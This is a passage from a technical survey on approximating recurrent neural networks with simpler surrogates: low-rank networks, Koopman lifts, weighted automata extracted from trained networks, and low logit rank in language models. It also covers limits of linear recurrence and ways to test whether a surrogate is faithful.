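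A surrogate may need more regions than fixed points, because guiding trajectories can require a region that has no fixed point. In Tamura and Tanaka's example, a reduced Dadras model has six regions for five fixed points.

### Low-rank networks with a few nonlinear variables

If the recurrent weights have low rank, a large network can reduce exactly to a few variables without becoming linear. Consider the update

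h' = ah + MNᵀφ(h),

where a is the fraction of its activity that each unit retains, φ is a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately, and M and N have r columns each. If h = Mz at some step, then

h' = aMz + MNᵀφ(Mz) = M(az + Nᵀφ(Mz)).

The next state therefore has the same form, and the r latent variables evolve as

z' = az + Nᵀφ(Mz).

*Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, 2024) gives the conditions for this reduction. The network must start in the space spanned by the columns of M, and any noise must stay in that space. An input that enters along other directions adds one variable per channel to track its decaying effect.

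The reduction is simpler if the nonlinearity acts after the weights, as in h' = φ(MNᵀh + Bu). Setting z = Nᵀh gives z' = Nᵀφ(Mz + Bu), which is exact from any starting state. For example, suppose 1,000 tanh units all connect to one another and to themselves with weight 0.0015. Then z' = 1.5 tanh(z). This one-variable model has stable states at ±1.288 and an unstable one at zero, a combination that no linear model of any order can reproduce.

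Few trained networks have weights of exactly low rank, but a low-rank network can still approximate their activity. *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs* (Valente, Pillow and Ostojic, 2022) introduced a method for this called LINT. It adjusts M, N and the input weights to minimise the squared difference between the activity of the original units and that of their counterparts in the low-rank network.

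LINT was tested on full-rank tanh networks trained on two tasks. A rank-1 network was enough to reproduce the activity for context-dependent decision-making, and a rank-2 network was enough for a task that required comparing two stimuli across a delay. The low-rank networks also solved the tasks with the original readouts, although they had not been trained to do so. Keeping only the largest singular components of the original weights worked much worse, and needed rank 4 or 5 on the decision-making task to come close to LINT's rank-1 network. Krause and colleagues' count of 88 singular components may likewise be a poor guide to how many latent variables a surrogate needs.

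The rank-1 network also showed how the original switched between contexts. Two groups of units received strong but different input from the context cues. The cue pushed one group towards the flat part of tanh, where units respond weakly to further input, and left the other responsive. Silencing either group in the surrogate impaired performance in only one context. Silencing the same units in the original network had the same effect, although the groups were not visible in its weights. This is evidence of intervention faithfulness, but only for silencing these groups.

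The fitted weights are less reliable than the fitted activity. When the original network was low-rank and LINT was given the correct rank, the fitted activity matched the original with an R² between 0.91 and 0.98. But the fitted weights had correlations of only 0.39 to 0.57 with the true ones, because many weight matrices produce the same activity.

The required rank also depends on the task. In one test, networks had to recall the stimulus from K items earlier, and the rank that LINT needed grew linearly with K. A low-rank surrogate is also not necessarily simple. With enough units, a rank-r network can approximate any system of r variables, so even a rank-2 surrogate can have very complicated dynamics, although two variables can at least be plotted.

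For low-rank networks with piecewise-linear units, Pals and colleagues showed how to find every fixed point. A network of H ReLU units has up to 2ᴴ regions, so checking each one is impossible for large H. In a rank-r network, however, all the fixed points lie in the r-dimensional space of z. Each unit's threshold cuts this space with a flat boundary, and H such boundaries create at most

1 + H + H(H − 1)/2 + …

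regions, where the sum continues up to the number of ways to choose r units from H. Solving r linear equations in each region then finds every fixed point, whereas minimising the network's speed from many starting states can miss some.

For 100 units and rank 2, this means at most 5,051 regions instead of about 10³⁰. At rank 5 the limit is about 79 million, so the method is practical only for small r. The number of regions also limits how many isolated fixed points a low-rank surrogate can reproduce. At rank 1, H units give at most H + 1 regions, so reproducing Q isolated fixed points takes at least Q − 1 ReLU units.

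A low-rank nonlinear model still does not obey superposition, so its impulse response does not determine its response to other inputs. The Hankel rank and the error bound for balanced truncation do not apply to it either. LINT's match to the recorded activity has been shown only on the trials used for fitting and testing, and stronger inputs could make the two networks' activity diverge.

### Lifting the state to make its update linear

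Koopman models apply a linear update to functions of the hidden state instead of the state itself. For a network with update h' = F(h), the Koopman operator maps any function g(h) to g(F(h)), its value one step later. The operator is linear in g even if F is not, because the next value of g₁ + g₂ is the sum of their next values, but it acts on an infinite-dimensional space of functions.

A finite model requires a finite set of functions whose next values are all fixed linear combinations of their current values. Their span is called Koopman invariant. *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems* (2026) also requires this span to include the original state, so that the linear model describes the state directly.

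Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*, gave a family of continuous-time systems for which this works exactly. A similar system in discrete time is

x₁' = 0.9x₁,  x₂' = 0.5x₂ + x₁².

The only nonlinear term is x₁². Add it as a third variable, x₃ = x₁². Its next value is (0.9x₁)² = 0.81x₃, so the system becomes

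x₁' = 0.9x₁,  x₂' = 0.5x₂ + x₃,  x₃' = 0.81x₃.

The lifted model is linear and exact. If x₁ starts at 1 and x₂ at 0, both the original system and the lifted model give x₂ the values 0, 1, 1.31 and 1.311. Doubling the starting value of x₁ multiplies these values by four, because x₃ then starts at 4 instead of 1. The lifted model uses three variables to describe a system with two, and its eigenvalue of 0.81 is 0.9 squared, so its order and eigenvalues don't show how many separate memories the system has.

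For most nonlinear systems, no finite set of functions closes like this. If the first update were x₁' = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₁², the next value of x₁² would contain x₁⁴, whose next value would contain x₁⁸, and so on. People then choose a finite set of functions and fit a linear update by least squares, which gives only an approximation. The set can become very large. For 100 hidden units, there are 5,151 products of up to two units (counting the constant) and 176,851 of up to three.

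Inputs cause another difficulty. If the first update is x₁' = 0.9x₁ + u, then

x₃' = 0.81x₃ + 1.8x₁u + u².

One can treat u² as an extra input, but the term x₁u multiplies the state by the input, so the lifted model is bilinear. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's corrected model of "not good" also contained such terms. Exact lifts for systems without input may therefore be of limited use for networks that read long sequences.

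### Why continuous lifts merge separate attractors

Even without inputs, a finite lift usually fails for a network with several stable states. Suppose a continuous list of functions g(h) exactly satisfies g(h') = Ag(h) for the unit h' = tanh(1.5h). One copy of the unit starts at a small positive value ε and another starts at 0.

The hidden states stay between −1 and 1, so g stays bounded. Repeated multiplication by A can therefore enlarge the gap between the two lifted trajectories by at most a constant factor c, which does not depend on ε. The first copy approaches 0.859 and the second stays at 0, so the gap approaches the distance between g(0.859) and g(0). That distance is therefore at most c times the distance between g(ε) and g(0), for every ε. Since g is continuous, g(ε) approaches g(0) as ε shrinks to zero, so g(0.859) must equal g(0). The same argument applies to −0.859. Because g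 has the same value at all three fixed points, the lifted model cannot include h itself among its functions.

*Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets* (Liu, Ozay and Sontag, 2023) proves the general theorem in continuous time. If all trajectories in a connected region stay bounded and the region contains at most countably many limit sets, such as fixed points and cycles, then any continuous lift to a finite-dimensional linear system maps all of these limit sets to the same set.

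A linear system with an eigenvalue of 1 can have a whole line of fixed points. Brunton and colleagues had argued that no finite linear lift containing the state could represent several fixed points, but their argument relied on a linear system having only one. Liu and colleagues describe a system with two isolated fixed points that has a smooth, one-to-one linear lift, which is possible because some of its trajectories are unbounded.

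Excluding the boundary between attractors can also make an exact lift possible. One of Liu and colleagues' examples is the continuous-time system

dx/dt = x − x³,

which has stable states at 1 and −1 and an unstable one at 0. Away from zero, y = 1/x² − 1 satisfies dy/dt = −2y exactly. Adding the sign of x as a second variable, which stays constant along each trajectory, distinguishes the two stable states and allows x to be recovered. However, y grows without limit as x approaches zero: at x = 0.01 it is already 9,999. A memory network changes its stored value by crossing exactly this kind of boundary, so the lift breaks down when the network updates its memory.

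A similar lift works for a stable limit cycle if one excludes the unstable fixed point at its centre. Liu and colleagues give a two-variable example in which the direction from the centre rotates steadily and a function of the distance from the centre decays to zero. The linear model has no stable limit cycle, but the lift always places the direction on a circle of radius 1, so disturbances to the size of the oscillation affect only the decaying variable.

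Liu and colleagues also proved that more data do not solve the problem for lifts learned from examples. If the samples eventually cover the whole region and are close enough together in time, no continuous lift that separates two attractors can keep fitting the data perfectly. Polynomial and neural-network lifts are continuous, so training them towards zero error pushes them to merge the attractors. A lift can still keep the attractors apart if some prediction error remains. Fitting a separate lift for each attractor avoids this conflict, but the surrogate then needs a rule for switching between lifts.

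## Networks that read symbols: one transition matrix per symbol

The surrogates in the previous section switch between linear models according to the hidden state. If a network reads letters or words, the input can do the switching instead. A weighted automaton has a separate matrix M for each symbol. It starts in a state α, written as a row vector, multiplies the state by the matrix of each symbol it reads, and turns the final state into a number with a column vector β. For the string abc, the output is

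f(abc) = αM_aM_bM_cβ.

The update is linear in the state, but each symbol selects a matrix that multiplies the state instead of adding a term to it. The model therefore no longer has to obey superposition, although most of realisation theory still applies.

### Parity

The simplest example is parity, whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. Let f(w) = (−1)^(number of 1s in w), so f is 1 for even strings and −1 for odd ones. A weighted automaton needs only one state variable to compute f, with α = β = 1, M₀ = 1 and M₁ = −1. If the output must be 0 for even strings and 1 for odd ones, the function is g = (1 − f)/2, and the automaton needs a second state variable to hold the constant.

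A linear model with a fixed A and additive input cannot compute either version. In such a model, changing the second symbol from 0 to 1 has the same effect whatever the first symbol is, but f(01) − f(00) = −2, while f(11) − f(10) = 2. Adding more state variables would not help. On random strings of a fixed length of two or more, parity is uncorrelated with every individual symbol, so the additive model with the lowest mean squared error for f outputs 0 for every string.

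A weighted automaton can also handle "not good". Let its state be (1, m, T), where T is a running total of sentiment and m is the sign to apply to the next word. The word "good" adds m to T, and "bad" subtracts m from T. The word "not" sets m to −1, and every other word sets m to 1. These updates are linear in the state, so three state variables are enough for a rule that no additive model can represent.

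### The Hankel matrix of a function on strings

For strings, the Hankel matrix has a row for every prefix u and a column for every suffix v, with entries

H(u, v) = f(uv).

Carlyle and Paz (1971) and Fliess (1974) proved that some weighted automaton computes f if and only if this infinite table has finite rank, and that the rank is the smallest number of states such an automaton can have. As with impulse responses, the rank cannot exceed the number of states because the table factors through the state. Each entry f(uv) is αM_u times M_vβ, where M_u is the product of the matrices for the symbols in u.

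The rest of the proof constructs an automaton from the table. Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, applied this construction to trained networks, using only their outputs:

1. Choose finite sets of prefixes and suffixes, both including the empty string ε. For every prefix in the set, include all of its own prefixes.
2. Query the network to fill the table H with the values f(uv). For each symbol σ, also fill a table H_σ with the values f(uσv).
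3. Factor H into PS with inner dimension r, usually by a truncated SVD.
4. Compute M_σ = P⁺H_σS⁺ for each symbol, where ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse. Multiply the ε row of H by S⁺ to get α, and multiply P⁺ by the ε column to get β.

This is the Ho-Kalman algorithm with one shifted table per symbol. If the finite table has the same rank as the infinite one and r equals that rank, the result is an exact minimal automaton.

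For the 0/1 version of parity, the strings ε and 1 are enough as both prefixes and suffixes:

H = H₀ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]],  H₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]].

Setting P to the identity and S to H gives α = (1, 0), β = (0, 1)ᵀ, M₀ equal to the identity, and M₁ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. This is the usual two-state parity machine. Reading a 1 swaps the entries of the state, so the state is (1, 0) after an even number of 1s and (0, 1) after an odd number.

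Another factorisation gives α = (½, −½), β = (1, 1)ᵀ and M₁ = [[1, 0], [0, −1]], with M₀ unchanged. The outputs are the same, but one state variable is now constant and the other alternates in sign, so neither stands for "even" or "odd". As with other minimal realisations, changing coordinates changes the state variables but not the number of states or the eigenvalues of each symbol's matrix (1 and −1 for M₁).

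The table can become too large to write out. An alphabet of ten symbols has 10 billion strings of length 10. But if an automaton with five states computes the function, its values on all those strings can be computed from a chain of ten small arrays containing 2,100 numbers in total. Li, Precup and Rabusseau (2020), in *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, used this structure to run the construction without writing out the table.

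### Second-order linear networks

An ordinary recurrent network adds the input's contribution to the recurrent one. A second-order network multiplies every input entry by every hidden unit:

h'ₖ = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼₖuᵢhⱼ,

usually followed by an activation function. Suppose the activation is the identity and each symbol enters as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that symbol's position and 0s elsewhere. Only the weights for that symbol then remain in the sum, and they form its transition matrix. Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2019), in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, proved that these linear second-order networks and weighted automata compute exactly the same functions, with as many hidden units as states.

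The network form also accepts continuous inputs, which it uses as weights to sum the symbols' matrices. For parity, an input (p₀, p₁) gives the update x' = (p₀ − p₁)x. If p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that an unclear symbol is 0 or 1, and the symbols are independent, the output is the expected value of f. An input of (½, ½) sets the state to zero, because the parity of a string with one completely unknown symbol is unknown. Rabusseau and colleagues extended the spectral construction to continuous inputs, with a guarantee that it recovers the right function given enough data.

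### Automata extracted from trained GRUs

LSTMs and GRUs are not linear second-order networks, so an extracted automaton can usually only approximate them. Ayache and colleagues tested how good the approximation is for GRUs trained to predict the next symbol. As f, they used the probability of a whole string, which is the product of the GRU's predicted probabilities for each symbol in it. They used 48 synthetic datasets from a competition, generated by probabilistic automata and hidden Markov models with 6 to 73 states. They also used two real datasets, one of English verbs spelled out in characters and one of fuel-consumption readings from trucks.

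They compared perplexities by dividing the network's by the automaton's, so a ratio of 1 means that the two predict equally well and a lower ratio means that the automaton is worse. A second score, NDCG₅, measures how well the automaton picks out the five symbols that the network considers most likely to come next, with 1 as a perfect score. These are some of the results on the synthetic test strings:

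| Dataset | States | Perplexity ratio | Strings with negative output | NDCG₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 15 | 1.000 | 0% | 1.000 |
| 37 | 11 | 1.000 | 0% | 0.999 |
| 34 | 96 | 0.999 | 41% | 0.574 |
| 47 | 84 | 0.939 | 31% | 0.485 |
| 18 | 88 | 0.745 | 24% | 0.595 |
| 9 | 16 | 0.368 | 25% | 0.792 |

The first four columns describe the automaton with the best perplexity ratio, and the last gives the best NDCG₅ from any automaton. Datasets 9 and 18 were the only clear failures on perplexity. On dataset 9, the automaton's perplexity was 2.7 times the network's. On dataset 37, an automaton with 11 states matched the network's perplexity, although the process that generated the data had 69 states.

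Agreement on next symbols was less consistent. Of the 47 synthetic datasets in Ayache and colleagues' results table, 28 had an NDCG₅ above 0.9, but 12 were below 0.8. On dataset 34, no automaton ranked the next symbols well, even though the perplexities were almost identical. All the scores are somewhat optimistic, because Ayache and colleagues tried many settings on the same strings and reported the best result.

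The construction does not keep outputs between 0 and 1, so a truncated or noisy table can give an automaton that assigns negative "probabilities" to some strings. On nine of the 47 datasets, this happened for more than 30% of the test strings. Ayache and colleagues treated these outputs as zero, replacing them with 10⁻³⁰ so that they could compute perplexity. They argued that the strings must be very unlikely under the network, because the perplexity would otherwise be enormous. If such strings held 1% of the probability in the test set, the replacement would roughly double the perplexity. This supports using the automaton as a model of common strings, but its outputs for rare strings mean very little.

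Ayache and colleagues chose the table's prefixes and suffixes by drawing strings uniformly at random and taking all the prefixes and suffixes of each. On the English verbs, doubling their number from 400 to 800 clearly improved NDCG₅. But no one can establish from a finite table alone that it has the full rank. Suppose a network behaves differently only after reading one string of five symbols. With 20 symbols in the alphabet, the chance that a random string has that sequence at a given position is 1 in 3.2 million. The table would almost certainly miss it, and the automaton would still match the network on every string in the table.

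Ayache and colleagues also acknowledged that automata with many states are hard to read. They suggested using a lower rank when readability matters more than accuracy. On dataset 24, five states gave a perplexity ratio and an NDCG₅ of 0.998, but whether so few states are enough depends on the network.

### The best approximation for a one-letter alphabet

As in the Ho-Kalman algorithm, the truncated table is generally not a Hankel matrix. Entries that stand for the same string, such as H(a, ba) and H(ab, a), may now differ, and if they do, no automaton has exactly this table. The spectral construction still produces an automaton, but it may not be the best one of its size.

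Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau (2021), in *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling*, solved this problem for alphabets with a single letter. Each string is then determined by its length, so f is a sequence of numbers, like an impulse response. They used a theorem of Adamyan, Arov and Krein, which shows that some Hankel matrix of rank r has an error of exactly σᵣ₊₁, the first discarded singular value. No matrix of rank r has a smaller error, so requiring the approximation to be a Hankel matrix does not increase the minimum error in this case. The error is measured in the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the difference between the two tables can stretch a vector.

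The sequence f(n) = 0.9ⁿ + 0.5ⁿ from the Ho-Kalman example has singular values 5.98 and 0.62. The theorem's formula gives 1.52 × 0.864ⁿ as the best one-state approximation, with an error of 0.62. The square root of the summed squared differences between the two sequences is also at most 0.62. The reduced model's time constant depends on the method used, and is 6.8 steps here compared with 6.0 for balanced truncation.

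A trained network's table usually has infinite rank, so Lacroce and colleagues first approximate it with a large finite table. Their result approaches the optimum as the finite table grows. They describe the one-letter case as a first step because the theorem relies on identifying each string with a whole number, its length. With two letters, different strings such as ab and ba can have the same length.

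### Low-rank logits in language models

Modern language models have too many tokens and possible strings for researchers to compute their full tables, but researchers can sample parts of them. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, did this with logits, the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. Each row of their table is a history h, and each column pairs a future f with a possible next token z. The entry is the logit of z after the model has read h followed by f, minus the average logit over all tokens.

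The study covered OLMo (1 and 7 billion parameters), Llama and Gemma (1 billion each) and Mamba (1.4 billion). Its largest tables used about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, with the 50 most likely tokens for each future. The i-th singular value fell roughly in proportion to i^−α, with α = 0.536 for OLMo-7b. An untrained OLMo-1b had α = 0.374, so the structure comes from training.

If α is above ½, a fixed rank can achieve a given relative error however large the table becomes. Below that threshold, the required rank grows in proportion to the table. The trained models were only just above the threshold, and Golowich and colleagues note that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as tables grow. They also approximated the tables with ranks from 5 to 500, converted the results back into probabilities, and used KL divergence to measure how far these were from the model's own predictions.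 The average divergence fell as a power of the rank and behaved similarly in smaller and larger tables.

But the error falls slowly. A follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), found that the average absolute error in OLMo2-1b's logits fell with rank r as about r^−0.1 over the same range of ranks. Increasing the rank from 5 to 500 removed only 37% of the error, and halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank. "Approximately low rank" here means that the required rank does not seem to grow with the table, but it may still be very large.

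A text-generation experiment gives stronger evidence for linear structure. Golowich and colleagues expressed the row for a new prompt as a weighted sum of the rows for 40,000 other histories. They then generated 15 tokens by applying the same weights to the logits that OLMo-1b produced after those histories. The results were closer to the model's normal predictions than those of an earlier training checkpoint or of the same model limited to its last five tokens. This held even when they turned the histories into nonsense by shuffling tokens among them. Finding the weights still required querying the model on the new prompt.

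### Low-rank logits and low-rank probabilities

In a weighted automaton for a language model, the probability of a string is linear in the automaton's state. In a model with low logit rank, the logits are linear in the state, and a softmax converts them into probabilities. A model can have either property without the other.

Suppose a model writes strings of a's and b's. Each a raises the log-odds that the next letter is a by 1, and each b lowers them by 1. The log-odds after a history and a future are the sum of their separate contributions. For contributions of 0, 1 and 2, the two tables are

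log-odds: [[0, 1, 2], [1, 2, 3], [2, 3, 4]]

probabilities: [[0.50, 0.73, 0.88], [0.73, 0.88, 0.95], [0.88, 0.95, 0.98]].

The log-odds table stays at rank 2 no matter how many rows and columns we add. The probability table already has rank 3, and its rank keeps growing with its size, so no finite weighted automaton can compute this model's string probabilities exactly.

The reverse happens when a model picks one of two coins at random and outputs repeated flips of it, where one coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 50%. A weighted automaton with one state per coin gives the exact probability of every sequence. But the log-odds of the next flip are the logarithm of a ratio of sums, and the rank of their table grows without limit as the sequences get longer.

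Low logit rank corresponds to a different linear model, the input-switched affine network. It multiplies its state by a matrix that depends on the latest token and applies a softmax to a linear readout. Golowich and colleagues proved that a language model for sequences of length T can be written this way with d state variables exactly when its logit tables have rank at most d at every split between history and future. The matrices may depend on the position as well as the token. Using the same matrices at every position can multiply the number of state variables by T, so a model with 500 variables for 1,000 tokens could need 500,000.

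The output layer of a language model already limits the rank of its logits for a single next token, because it computes them all from one hidden vector. That limit does not apply to the table with longer futures, whose rank could grow exponentially with the length of the strings even if the single-token table had rank 1.

The equivalence holds for models of exactly low rank, but real models are only approximately low-rank. The follow-up paper gives an algorithm that learns an approximately low-rank model from logit queries in polynomial time. Its guarantee requires the error to fall much faster with rank than the measured r^−0.1. A simplified version of the algorithm, applied to the small story-writing model TinyStories-8M, produced mostly grammatical sentences, including one about a bear that "soundly looked down the newspaper". That surrogate had rank 4,000. A full 4,000 × 4,000 matrix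 has 16 million entries, and a general switched network needs one such matrix for each token, so such a surrogate can be much larger than the network it approximates.

### What nonlinear recurrence adds

Any machine with a fixed, finite set of states can be written as a weighted automaton whose matrices contain only 0s and 1s. Linear recurrence can therefore fall short only on tasks that require memory to grow with the input.

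Suppose a string has s zeros, a marker and t more zeros, and the output is 1 if s = t and 0 otherwise. The part of the Hankel matrix whose rows are prefixes ending in the marker and whose columns are strings of zeros is an infinite identity matrix, so no finite weighted automaton can compute this function. But a small one can compute 1 − 2(s − t)², which is positive only when s = t, so its sign solves the task. Whether a small linear model is enough therefore again depends on the readout.

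In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) allow for such readouts and for nonlinear functions between layers. They study networks whose update is linear in the state, with matrices that can depend on the input. Such a network computes a long product of matrices. A computer can multiply the matrices in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, so a sequence of 64,000 steps takes about 16 rounds. Nonlinear updates generally cannot be combined this way. Merrill and colleagues prove that, if a standard conjecture about the limits of parallel computation is true, nonlinear networks can solve some problems that linear ones cannot.

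Their main example is following a path through a graph. The network reads a starting node, a list of edges in order, and a target node, and must decide whether the path reaches the target. Each node has at most one outgoing edge. A nonlinear network can store the current node's number in its state and update it whenever it reads an edge that starts at that node. For a fixed number of nodes, a weighted automaton can do the same with one state per node and one symbol per edge, but larger graphs need more states.

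In Merrill and colleagues' experiments, all the networks did well on graphs of up to 100 nodes, the sizes used in training. On graphs of up to 300 nodes, only the nonlinear recurrent network stayed nearly perfect. A transformer and three networks with linear recurrence (Mamba, DeltaNet and RWKV-7) became substantially less accurate. Testing only within the training range would not have revealed this difference.

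Networks with linear recurrence also differ in which automata they can compute. Merrill and colleagues prove that four layers of DeltaNet or RWKV-7 can compute any weighted automaton with rational weights. DeltaNet multiplies its state by I − βkkᵀ, where k and β depend on the token. If k has length 1, this scales the state along k by 1 − β. When β is between 0 and 1, this factor is always positive, and a DeltaNet with fixed numerical precision cannot compute parity. Allowing β up to 2 lets the factor approach −1, the value that the parity automaton uses.

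Speed was a major reason for choosing linear recurrence in large language models, but this advantage may be shrinking. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) trained nonlinear LSTM and GRU variants with 7 billion parameters that reached perplexities comparable to those of similar transformers and Mamba-2 models. Their method guesses all the hidden states at once, linearises the network around the guess, solves the resulting linear recurrence in parallel and repeats; three rounds were enough. Each round's linear model is accurate for only one input sequence, so the method does not provide a linear surrogate for the network.

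### Errors that linear updates cannot correct

A linear model can have the right matrices for a task and still be unreliable on long inputs. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) traces this to how networks respond to small errors in their state.

Take an input sequence that should leave every stored value unchanged, such as two 1s in the parity task. Suppose the network represents each value g by a hidden state c_g, and the whole sequence acts on the state as h → Ah + b. An exact network must return every c_g to itself. Subtracting this condition for two values gives

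A(c_g − c_g') = c_g − c_g'.

A therefore leaves all differences between stored values unchanged. An error that moves the state from one value towards another is all or part of such a difference, so the network preserves the error too and cannot remove it without also erasing the stored information.

Suppose a parity automaton stores its value as 1 or −1 and should leave it unchanged when it reads a 0, but an estimation error adds 0.01 each time. Starting from −1, the state reaches 0 after 100 zeros, and further zeros make the automaton give the wrong parity. A nonlinear unit can avoid this by applying tanh(1.5h) when it reads a 0 and tanh(−1.5h) when it reads a 1. Its two stored values are the stable points ±0.859 from earlier, where each step shrinks small errors by about 60%. If every step adds 0.01, the total error levels off at about 0.017. An automaton extracted from such a unit could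 match it on short strings but diverge from it on long ones.

Chung and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 60 symbols and tested them on up to 1,000. The tasks were parity, counting modulo 6, and tracking the order of three objects through repeated rearrangements. The table gives the longest sequence length at which one-layer and two-layer networks were at least 90% accurate. A dash means the network did not learn the task even at the training lengths.

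| Network | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | Order of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba-3 | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| Mamba with negative factors | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Linear network with input-dependent gates | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| tanh network | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

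All the networks except the last have updates that are linear in the state, apart from a constant term. Their results varied widely, and some reached 1,000 symbols. The theorem rules out correcting errors, but a network with small enough errors can still stay accurate through a long sequence. Chung and colleagues compared the spread of hidden states that stand for the same value with the distance between different values. On the three-object task, the point at which the spread reached half that distance predicted the length at which accuracy failed.

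They also added random noise to the hidden state after 20 steps and tracked its effect. The tanh network removed the noise. In the Mamba variants the noise also faded, but only because the update shrinks the whole state, including the stored information. In the linear network with input-dependent gates, the noise grew.

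## Checking that the surrogate is faithful

A surrogate can match a network on the inputs used to build it but diverge from it on others. For example, a parity automaton with a small error in its state diverges on long strings. Held-out inputs, long free runs and inputs outside the fitting range test output faithfulness. Comparing hidden states tests state faithfulness, and perturbing both models in the same way tests intervention faithfulness.

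### Held-out inputs

The easiest test is to run both models on inputs that were not used to fit the surrogate or choose its order. The surrogate's output should be compared with the network's output rather than the correct answer, because two equally accurate models can still disagree.

Neighbouring steps of one run are nearly identical, so holding out random steps makes the test too easy. It is better to hold out whole sequences or experimental conditions. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) held out conditions when they fitted linear models to recordings from monkeys. The monkeys watched moving coloured dots with six levels of motion evidence and six of colour evidence, giving 36 combinations. For each fit, the researchers left out one combination and then predicted it. Its motion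 and colour levels still appeared in other combinations, so this tested whether the effects of motion and colour add together, as a linear model requires, but not how the models would handle a new level.

The score should also be compared with the highest score any model could reach. The best linear models accounted for only 27% of the variance in the recordings, which were noisy and included neurons that rarely fired. To test whether linear dynamics were the problem, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted a more flexible model, in which an input at one time could have any effect at any other time, but it did hardly any better. For a network without noise, the highest possible score is 100%, so a surrogate with an R² of 0.9 has missed a tenth of the variance.

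A surrogate can have high average agreement with the network and still fail on rare inputs. If 2% of reviews contain "not good", a surrogate that disagrees with the network on all of them can still agree with it on 98% of reviews.

### Long runs without correction

In a one-step test, the surrogate receives the network's true state before each prediction. In a free run, it receives only the starting state and the inputs, so its errors can build up.

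Suppose a network has a mode with eigenvalue 0.99 and the surrogate gives it 0.98. The one-step error is 1%, but a surrogate that just copied the last state would have the same error. After 100 steps without input, the network retains 37% of the original value and the surrogate 13%. A free run therefore has to last at least as long as the longest sequence the surrogate will handle. Chaotic networks are an exception, because even an excellent surrogate soon diverges from the network's trajectory. For these networks, one compares long-run statistics, such as how fast nearby trajectories separate.

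Rich inputs can also make a free run look better than it should. The *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* includes a network that controls a simulated arm and constantly receives feedback such as muscle lengths and hand position. A linear model and two nonlinear ones all seemed to capture the broad structure of its activity. But all three received the true inputs, so it is unclear how much of that structure came from their own dynamics. Switching off the inputs partway through a run would help separate the effects of the inputs from those of the dynamics, because any remaining activity must come from the recurrence.

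### Inputs outside the fitting range

A linear surrogate becomes less accurate as a tanh network saturates. For the unit h' = tanh(0.9h + u), the surrogate x' = 0.9x + u overstates the first response from rest by 1% at an input of 0.17, by 10% at 0.55 and by 31% at 1. A curve of error against input size is more useful than a single score because it shows where the surrogate becomes unreliable. Similar curves would also be useful for sequence length and unfamiliar combinations of inputs.

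Networks that agree on familiar inputs can differ on unfamiliar ones. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained networks of 50 gated units to predict rewards in a task designed for mice. An odour signalled a reward 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later, which came on every trial in one version of the task and on 90% of trials in the other.

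Training on the first version never included a missing reward, so it did not determine how long a network should take to return to its resting state after one. When a reward was left out, the twelve networks trained on this version took varying times to return, and all of them took longer than any network trained on the second version. A surrogate has to be checked against the particular network it replaces, because another network trained on the same task may respond differently to a missing reward.

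### Matching hidden states in both directions

To test state faithfulness, a researcher fits a linear map between the two models' states on some runs and measures its error on others. Errors in predicting the network's state from the surrogate's show what the surrogate lacks, such as the unread third unit in the Ho-Kalman example, and errors in the reverse direction show what the surrogate has added.

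The second direction is easy to forget, but it is still needed when a model predicts well. Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, generated data from a hidden Markov model that cycled through four states, then trained 400 other hidden Markov models with 4 to 15 states on the data. All 400 did well at co-smoothing, which is predicting some neurons from the activity of others. The true state was easy to decode from any of them, but how well their states could be decoded from the true state varied widely, with little relation to their prediction scores. One poor model contained the correct cycle plus extra states leading into and out of it. Its predictions did not suffer because the extra states produced the same outputs as the real ones.

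Dabholkar and Barak's remedy is to freeze the model and fit a new readout to neurons it has not seen, using only a few trials. Superfluous states then make the readout less accurate because they split the data among more estimates. When one state covers two time steps, k trials give 2k observations for estimating its output, whereas a model with a separate state for each step has only k observations per estimate, and so twice the variance. Among models whose ordinary scores were almost as good as the true model's, the score with a readout fitted on six trials closely tracked how much superfluous structure they had added.

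For real recordings, where nobody knows the true state, they decoded each model's latent variables from those of every other model. If a model has many features that the others lack, those features are probably artefacts of the model. An artificial network's hidden state is available, so the surrogate can be compared with it directly.

The *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* provides similar measures, along with simulated recordings from networks trained on three tasks:

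| Measure | What it compares | Fault it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Rate R² | True firing rates and the model's | Missing features |
| State R² | The model's latent variables and their best linear prediction from the true hidden state | Invented features |
| Input R² | True inputs and their best linear prediction from the inferred inputs | Dynamics mistaken for input |
| Co-smoothing | Spikes of held-out neurons and the model's predictions | Missing features, without access to the truth |
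| Cycle-consistency | The model's latent variables and their reconstruction from its own predicted rates | Invented features, without access to the truth |

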